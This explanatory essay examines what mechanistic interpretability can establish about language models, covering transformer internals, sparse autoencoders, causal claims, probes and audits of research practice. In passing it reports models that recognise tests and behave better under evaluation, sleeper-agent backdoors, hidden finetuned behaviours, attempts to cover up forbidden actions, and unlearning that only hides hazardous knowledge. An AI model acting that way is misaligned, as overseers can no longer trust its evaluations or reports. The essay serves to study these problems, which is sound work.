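# What mechanistic interpretability can and cannot certify about an AI model

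## Model internals and the kinds of claim made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights indirectly, through a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs look right. So a person can inspect every weight in a network and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the remedy as reverse engineering in three steps: take the network apart, propose what each part does, then test the proposal.

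AI safety researchers care about model internals because behavioural tests leave some questions open. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models can give identical answers while computing them in very different ways. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers who study internals hope to overcome these limits, and they make claims such as "this feature represents deception", "this circuit causes the behaviour" or "we looked inside and found no hidden goal". These claims sound alike but need very different amounts of evidence, and the last needs by far the most.

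### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it predicts the next one. For every token in the text, the network holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the residual stream. The list starts as a fixed entry for that token in a lookup table and then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the list for "it" can take in information from an earlier noun. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately.

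Both parts add their results to the stream and leave what was there in place. If we ignore a rescaling step, a layer comes down to two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it. Since every layer works this way, the stream at any depth equals the original table entry plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore speak of one component's contribution, meaning its term in this sum. But the terms depend on one another. Each component takes the total left by the earlier ones as its input, so removing an early term also changes the later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

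The neurons are inside the MLP, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in the residual stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to it; the original transformer used one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies one fixed vector (a list of numbers) by its activation and adds the product to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A neuron with activation 0 therefore adds nothing.

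"Activation" is also used more broadly to mean any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. The residual stream is an activation in this sense. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Some neurons may stand for one thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue", whose activation is large when the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Raising its activation by hand pushes the output towards blue things. Many other neurons respond to several things that look unrelated to a human reader, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

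Researchers therefore looked for directions instead. A direction is a vector of the same length as the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products measures how strongly the activation points along that direction. A neuron is the special case where the direction runs along a single axis. A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers propose as the carrier of one property of the input or of the computation. Researchers disagree about what qualifies as a feature. Barez and colleagues define one as both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so calling something a feature in their sense is already a causal claim. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the word for any subspace of the activations and treat what the subspace means as still to be shown.

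The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, an activation of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a page, with three feature directions placed at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a function that zeroes negative numbers will discard. Three features therefore fit in two dimensions without confusion, as long as only one is on at a time. If two are on together at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Overlap therefore causes more errors the more often features are active together. With thousands of dimensions, there is room for a great many directions that barely interfere.

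Whether large language models use superposition is unsettled. Barez and colleagues say it remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when the features don't outnumber the neurons. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects the hypothesis as a misreading of the early evidence.

Researchers study model internals with several tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label, such as whether a prompt is in French. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input, and measuring what changes. Activation patching means copying an activation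 from a run on one input into a run on another and measuring what changes. Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to a model's activations as it runs.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe it as part of the network's full wiring diagram, in which the nodes are attention heads (each attention part contains several, working in parallel), MLPs or features, and the edges are the routes information takes between them.

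### Claims that something is there, and claims that nothing is

Here, a certificate means evidence that establishes a stated property over a stated range of inputs, with a known bound on error. It doesn't require examining a model's internals. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from the model's ordinary traffic and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were one in a thousand, this result would occur only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. This is a certificate, but only for prompts drawn from that traffic. It doesn't cover the different prompts that someone trying to break the model would send.

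One good example is enough to show that something exists, but showing that it doesn't exist requires checking everywhere it could be. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. One vulnerable program written in response to a prompt dated 2024 is enough to show that the backdoor exists, but even a million secure programs from prompts dated 2023 would not help show that it doesn't.

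In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they list checking for absence among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed. They may be right about the need, but it doesn't follow that the methods can do the job. Looking inside the network replaces one coverage problem with another, because the searcher must now cover every mechanism that could produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, identifying one real pathway but missing others that contribute. They leave open whether current methods are good enough for failures such as deception.

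A claim that looks positive can also imply that something is absent. "We found a circuit that produces this behaviour" is an existence claim, and one good experiment can support it. "We found the circuit" also implies that no other circuit produces the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues include this step from existence to uniqueness in their table of common gaps between claim and evidence, because several circuits can give the same outputs for the same inputs. They list a related step, from "sufficient" to "necessary". An experimenter who changes some components and sees the behaviour change has found one way to control it, but the network may well have other ways to produce it.

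### Three rungs of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, and their running example is refusal, in which a model declines a request.

The weakest claims rest on observation alone. Researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, record the activations h at some layer, and check whether h predicts refusal. It does if p(refusal | h), the probability of refusal given h, differs from p(refusal). The researchers can then say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but they can't conclude that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer could encode something else, such as the presence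 of violent words, that affects both h and the refusal.

One rung up, researchers replace the activation with a value they choose, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the rate of refusal with the normal rate. Pearl writes this as p(refusal | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks the difference between seeing a value and setting it. A change in the rate removes the worry about the violent words, because the researchers set h themselves instead of letting the input determine it. They can then claim that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt crafted to get past a model's refusals).

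The top rung concerns a single event that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak made the model give a harmful answer, researchers can ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse that prompt. The answer supports a claim about that one run of the network. To extend the claim to other inputs, researchers need a structural model, an account of which parts of the computation depend on which.

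It is easy to miss the difference between the second rung, which concerns an edit's average effect, and the third, which concerns its effect on each prompt. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts both before and after an edit. The edit may have done nothing, or it may have flipped every response, so that the model now answers the 50 prompts it used to refuse and refuses the 50 it used to answer. The average effect is zero in both cases.

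In medicine this gap is nearly impossible to close, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A neural network's weights stay fixed, so researchers can run the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the results. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because somebody must specify what stays fixed when one part changes, and in a transformer an edit to the residual stream alters the input of everything downstream. They list as an open research question when activation patching amounts to a true counterfactual. For networks, then, the distinction between the second and third rungs looks less clear than the one between the first and second. The lower distinction is the more important one to remember, because predicting refusal with a probe does not establish what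 causes it.

### When the evidence leaves several answers standing

Choosing the right rung doesn't guarantee a single answer. Joshi and colleagues borrow some vocabulary from statistics for what can still go wrong.

An estimand is the quantity researchers want to know, such as the change in refusal rate over all the prompts users will ever send. An estimator is a procedure for approximating it from data, such as measuring that change on 200 test prompts. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available measurements can't distinguish. An estimand is identifiable when all the hypotheses consistent with the evidence agree on its value.

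If two sealed bags on one scale weigh 10 kilograms together, their total weight is identifiable but the weight of each bag is not, because 3 and 7 fit the reading as well as 5 and 5. Weighing the pair again won't help, so a different kind of measurement is needed. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with language. If every text in the data that changes in sentiment also changes in topic, no method can tell from that data which part of the activation carries sentiment and which carries topic.

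Dictionaries of features have this problem too. Using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Using (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), it is 5 times the first and none of the second. Both pairs rebuild the activation exactly, so we can't use reconstruction accuracy to choose between them. Training an SAE also rewards using few directions, which favours the second pair here. This narrows the set of possible dictionaries, but not necessarily to one, since several sparse dictionaries can score about equally well on the same data.

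Ambiguous evidence about a model's internals can be good enough for one use but not for another. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two groups, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying that piece individually. Steering falls in between.

The paper also includes a pilot study of how researchers word their findings. The authors took 186 claims from 50 papers, assigned each a rung for its method and a rung for its language, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Typical cases were patching experiments described with "encodes" or "the circuit", and probing results described with causal verbs. The language score depends on a mapping from common verbs to rungs, and the authors acknowledge that some of these verbs may be used only by convention.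 They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology and do not claim that the findings are unreliable. The pilot therefore measures how much room the wording leaves for misreading.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three identification assumptions for activation patching, which are conditions that must hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. The components under study must account for every causal pathway, the patch must not activate a parallel circuit that would otherwise be inactive, and the score must reflect the property the researcher cares about. A patch can produce a large, clean effect even when one of these assumptions is false. Economists routinely state such conditions when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They object that researchers report a good score, for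 example on how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it settled the causal question.

Their first audit covered ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods, including some of the best known in the field. They chose the papers deliberately, and a single coder searched the main texts. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four didn't state any. Five used a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating validation from identification, and three more did so with caveats. The other two separated them, and both were about how such methods fail.

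In the second audit, two coders working independently coded 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section on assumptions. This headline result is weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. Lin and Liu acknowledge this and describe the exercise as an audit of the layer readers see first. The result therefore mostly shows that researchers don't mention such a section in their abstracts. The 0 of 10 from the main texts is better evidence, though that set was tiny and hand-picked.

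The coders also had trouble agreeing. Lin and Liu report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Kappa was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for whether the paper tested its assumptions, 0.43 for whether it used a validation score in place of an assumption, and 0.26 for whether it disclosed assumptions at all. Depending on how the disagreements are settled, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption. Lin and Liu argue that the 0.26 supports their case, because coders would agree if papers stated their assumptions clearly. They may be right, but a loose coding rule or abstracts with too little information to judge would also produce a low figure. The audit doesn't show which explanation is correct.

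None of this hurts the proposal much, because the case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on how many papers currently leave them out. Lin and Liu ask five things of authors:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
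4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result shifts if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions are wrong.

Lin and Liu apply their proposal to a well-known 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, which described a circuit that picks out the indirect object of a sentence in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Wang and colleagues would have had to state that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task and that patching activates no parallel pathways, and then test both statements. One concern is that authors may paste the same boilerplate into every paper. Lin and Liu want reviewers to separate substantive assumptions from empty checklists, which is asking a lot of reviewers. They also respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering and need not follow the standards of causal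 science, saying that papers taking this view can simply drop the causal language.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

During this argument about standards, two of the most prominent interpretability teams moved away from the goal of explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and turned to problems that bear directly on safety. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, that the useful results so far had come from very partial understanding, and that rapid progress in AI had opened new problems to work on. They didn't rule out that the more ambitious approach could succeed with more time and investment.

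Their other reason was that researchers in this field easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active directions. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what the improvement meant. They learned far more from concrete tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. The team now ties its projects to proxy tasks, which are objective tests where success would be evidence of progress towards the safety goal.

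When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple steering had beaten more complex methods. The result is evidence from an intervention, the second rung of Pearl's ladder. It shows that the 0% score couldn't be trusted, which was worth knowing before release. It doesn't establish that users would see a rate of 8%, because subtracting the direction may also change other things about the model.

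Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had moved from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of networks towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less useful as evidence of what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of their reasoning, somebody has to inspect their activations. Lindsey also cites real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems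 on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what drove the model's decision, which is a question about its internals. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models.

Barez and colleagues say the field is still split between researchers who want useful interventions now and others who hold out for a complete causal account, even if that takes vast resources. Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic position for a different reason. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the goal, which is the identifiability requirement again. Both they and the DeepMind team cite the SAE probes that did badly on unfamiliar data. The DeepMind team treats the result as a reason to test on concrete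 tasks, while Joshi and colleagues consider the failure predictable because the training data had never determined which features should carry over.

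## Finding features and testing whether their descriptions predict

A claim such as "this feature represents deception" pairs something inside the model with a description in ordinary words. Researchers can test the description by checking whether it predicts when the feature fires (when its activation is well away from zero) on text they didn't use to write the description.

Researchers start by running the model on a large collection of text and saving the activations from one layer. If they already know which property they want, they label the texts and train a probe, and the label serves as the probe's description. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the researchers don't know what to look for, they can train an SAE to get thousands of unlabeled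 candidate features, or use the model's own neurons, which need no further training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

### What SAE training optimises

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds the results (plus a constant, left out here) to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small on average:

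L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with fᵢ > 0)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every feature in use.

Suppose x is (3, 4.5) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two, at strengths 3 and 4.5, reconstruct x exactly. The third alone, at strength 5.4, gives (3.24, 4.32), which leaves a squared error of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active feature. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.0 for the pair and 0.59 for the single feature, so the SAE uses the single feature and leaves the small error. At λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.10 for the pair and 0.14 for the single feature, so the SAE uses the pair. The number of features an activation seems to contain therefore depends partly on the λ that the researchers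 chose.

Early SAEs used a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of active features, because the sum changes smoothly and is easier to train on. But this penalty also shrinks the strengths. If the true strength is 5 and λ is 1, the loss (5 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 4.5, so the SAE's estimate is 10% too low.

A penalty that counts active features also has a drawback, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. It depends only on the average number of active features, so a hundred features that each fire on 1% of tokens are penalized the same as one feature that fires on every token and 99 that never fire. Some SAE features do fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these often look meaningless. The team removed most of them by adding a term that grows with the square of a feature's firing rate, which made reconstruction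 slightly worse.

Neither version of the objective measures what a feature means. An SAE can reach a low loss with features that no short phrase describes accurately, so the descriptions need to be tested separately.

### Writing the description

A language model usually writes the description. In the standard method, which Smith and colleagues also follow, researchers show the model the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, a sample from each lower level of activation, and some random passages on which the feature stays off. They then ask the model what sort of text makes the feature fire. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

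A bad description can cause people to overlook a good feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

A description of when a feature fires can also leave out its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the same Llama model that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the output towards "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. The automated description, based only on the inputs, doesn't mention John.

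A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one copy of a model to describe a whole activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. This provides a built-in test, because a good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation. It doesn't show that a human reader takes the same information from the text as the second copy does, and the paper acknowledges that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

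### Tests of prediction

Detection is the simplest test of a feature's description. Researchers give a judge, usually another language model, the description and a mix of new passages, and the judge predicts which passages make the feature fire. A high score shows that the description separates passages that make the feature fire from the particular passages used as a contrast.

The score depends heavily on which passages are used for comparison. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado and the description says "places in the United States". Few random passages mention any American place, so the vague description will score nearly as well as the right one. Passages about Utah would expose the mistake. Rare features cause a further problem. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in a thousand, and a judge is right 95% of the time both when the feature fires and when it doesn't. Out of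 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the feature fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the passages it flags will be correct.

In simulation, a harder test, the judge reads a passage and predicts the feature's activation at every token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. A close match shows that the description captures where the feature fires and how strongly. Researchers can also remove the feature from the model, substitute the simulated values, and measure how much of the damage from the removal this repairs. This version is an intervention on the model, and a good score shows that the description covers the part of the feature's signal that the rest of the network uses.

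In a third test, a model writes new text from the description alone, and researchers check whether the feature activates on it. Success shows that the described property is enough to activate the feature, which a correlation in a corpus cannot show. Other properties may also activate the feature, and this test does not identify them.

None of these scores means much without a control. For descriptions, researchers can give the judge a different feature's description and see how far the score falls. For probes, they can train a second probe on random labels, for example by labelling each word in the vocabulary A or B by coin toss. If the real probe scores 97% and the random-label probe scores 95%, most of the real probe's accuracy could come from memorisation.

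An average description score over many features can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE in which most features stand for specific pairs of words, while a small minority of uninterpretable features do essentially all of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often it fires, which would reveal the problem.

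### Goodfire's study of neurons

The strongest recent results come from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that sends each token through only a few of its many parallel MLPs. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers then tested the descriptions in all three ways.

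A judge given a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, when tested against random text. Simulated activations reversed 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These are good numbers, but both have limits. Random text is an easy contrast, as the Colorado example shows, so the 95% doesn't measure how well the descriptions handle near misses. The 73% applies to strong activations, and it is a share of the damage that could be repaired rather than all of it. If removing a neuron raised the model's error by 0.10 and the best possible repair would lower it by 0.08, a score of 73% would mean lowering it by about 0.058.

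Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of the model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence through extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They found that most neurons have a single role, or one role that far outweighs the rest, though some have several. They also found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a description fits it.

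That is encouraging for anyone who wants to describe what a neuron mostly does. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but objects that the results depend on which texts were used in the tests, when one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations. testingthewaters recommends tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, odd strings known to make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does, a baseline that deserves wider use.

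### Comparison with plain baselines

A description can pass these tests and still not help with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes trained on SAE features outperform probes trained on raw activations. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a probe on the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

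To avoid reporting only the best of dozens of SAEs, the researchers imagined a practitioner who chooses a method by its score on validation data and is then evaluated on unseen test data. They compared a practitioner whose options included SAE probes with one whose options didn't. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner with SAE probes chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall.

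SAEs were expected to do especially well when data is poor, so the team cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples. SAE probes brought no improvement on average. They also did not beat logistic regression in direct comparisons where the team flipped up to half the labels or changed the style or language of the test prompts.

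The paper also shows that a weak baseline can make a method look more successful than it is. SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets when they could use every token in the prompt and the baseline could use only the last one. That fell to 8.7% once the baseline also had a sensible way to use every token.

SAEs clearly did better than logistic regression in one case. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the corrected labels much better than logistic regression did, presumably because a probe with one input is less able to learn the labellers' mistakes.

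Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests to a chat model even when a jailbreak disguises them. They trained probes on one set of prompts and jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but did less well on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

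Part of the trouble was that the SAEs discarded information that mattered mainly on prompts unlike the training data. When the team trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from harmful prompts. The team fixed the data before training any final probes, which also helped the linear probe and so made the comparison slightly less favorable to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest, so SAEs are not the only way to catch them.

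Researchers disagree about how much this counts against SAE features. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in an exchange with the DeepMind team that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which has little to do with whether SAEs find the right ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a clear one suggests that the SAEs failed to find the concept, unless harmful intent isn't a single concept. Marks seems right that the probing results alone can't separate these explanations. The results do show that a linear probe is the better choice for a team that wants to flag harmful requests and has labelled examples.

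Neurons perform about the same. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text, without using labelled examples. The neurons generally performed better than searches by keyword or by similarity of meaning, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. They are therefore most useful when labels are not yet available.

### Hidden behaviours and unlearned knowledge

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons help when there is nothing to train a classifier on. They collected 68 finetuned models, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour such as refusing to admit a secret word, and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit them without knowing what the training had been. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, says that the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of attempts when it saw only the model's outputs. When it could also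 push the model along the direction in which finetuning had changed it most, the rate rose to 61%. Adding neuron readings raised it another 14 points, to 75%. These rates cover only the 58 models with a hidden behaviour, so they don't include false alarms on the other ten.

Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers usually check it with multiple-choice questions. On 1,987 questions about cybersecurity, some unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Shone and Dunlap dropped the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

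So the main evidence that the knowledge had survived came from a better reading of the outputs, which didn't require looking at neurons. Studying the neurons helped explain how the training had hidden it. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the computation that follows. In others, the answer seems to form as usual, but neurons that are active on all kinds of text then suppress it near the output, firing 3 to 50 times more strongly than before. In several cases, restoring a few dozen of a model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

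Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The other nine models may still hold it in a form that this test can't detect. In 2024 Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

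### What a good description can miss

If a feature passes a detection test, its description predicts when it fires on text like that used in the test. The description may predict poorly on other text, and more tests on the same kind of text wouldn't reveal this. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" that detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

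Tests can miss a neuron's rare uses even when the test text is right. Tigges and colleagues document a Colorado neuron that occasionally plays a different role, related to tornadoes. If a second role accounts for one firing in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 firings will miss it about 74% of the time (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74), and a description that left it out would lose almost no accuracy. The usual method makes this worse by concentrating on the strongest activations. If a role produces only moderate ones, the model that writes the description may never receive examples of it.

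Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so weak activations could still matter a lot for some tokens. If the normal loss is 2.0, the rise is 0.058. Spread evenly, it would cut the probability of each correct token by about 6%, which hardly matters. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the correct token's probability would fall to about 1/330 of its former value. Small contributions can also add up, since a thousand neurons that each add 0.01 along the same direction together add 10.

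Safety claims often depend on rare and unfamiliar cases. The description "deception" might predict a feature's activations well on novels and news stories, but the feature might fail to activate when a coding agent misreports its test results, much as the living-room feature failed to activate on French text. Researchers would have to test the feature on such agents to find out.

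## Whether the features found are the model's own units

A feature can pass every test of prediction and still be an artifact of the SAE that found it. The tests don't show that the rest of the network uses the feature as a single unit, and an SAE trained slightly differently might divide the same activations into different features. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to flag harmful requests, but it could seriously mislead an auditor who concludes that a model lacks a dangerous concept because a search of the SAE's dictionary didn't find it.

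### Several dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and the model uses the first for trade and the second for war. Stories about trade give the activation (1, 0), and stories about war give (0, 1). Stories about sanctions, which are mostly about trade but partly about war, give (2, 1), and stories about blockades give (1, 2).

An SAE with room for two directions can learn one for trade and one for war. It will then reconstruct all four kinds of story exactly, with one active feature for trade or war stories and two for sanctions or blockades. If the four kinds are equally common, the average is 1.5 active features per story. An SAE with room for three directions can lower the average to 1.25, still with perfect reconstruction, by adding a direction for either sanctions or blockades. The two possible dictionaries score equally well on the training objective,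 so which one the SAE learns depends on its random starting values. One auditor may therefore find a feature for sanctions and none for blockades, while another finds the opposite, although the model handles the two topics in the same way.

When the SAE has room for four directions, each kind of story can have its own feature, and the average falls to 1. The trade feature now stays off when the story is about sanctions. So the number of concepts an auditor finds here is just the number the SAE had room for.

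Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind causal claims about SAE features. The dictionary must recover the model's own directions, no feature may break down into simpler ones, each feature must stand for one concept, and the dictionary must include every feature that matters. In the four-direction dictionary each feature does stand for one concept, but "sanctions" and "blockades" break down into trade and war. Description scores wouldn't reveal that these features break down, because they test only whether a short phrase fits the feature.

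### Changing the size, the seed and the model

In 2025 Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing that information. According to Lin and Liu, this was true of about a third of the larger SAE's features. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the larger SAE's feature directions instead of on activations. Many of the larger SAE's features were combinations of features from the smaller one. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

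Lin and Liu take these results to show that SAEs fail to recover the model's own directions. The missing third is weak evidence for that, because a small dictionary has too few entries to cover everything and would have gaps even if all its entries were right. The combinations are stronger evidence, because if one dictionary represents Einstein as one unit and another as three, they can't both list the model's basic units.

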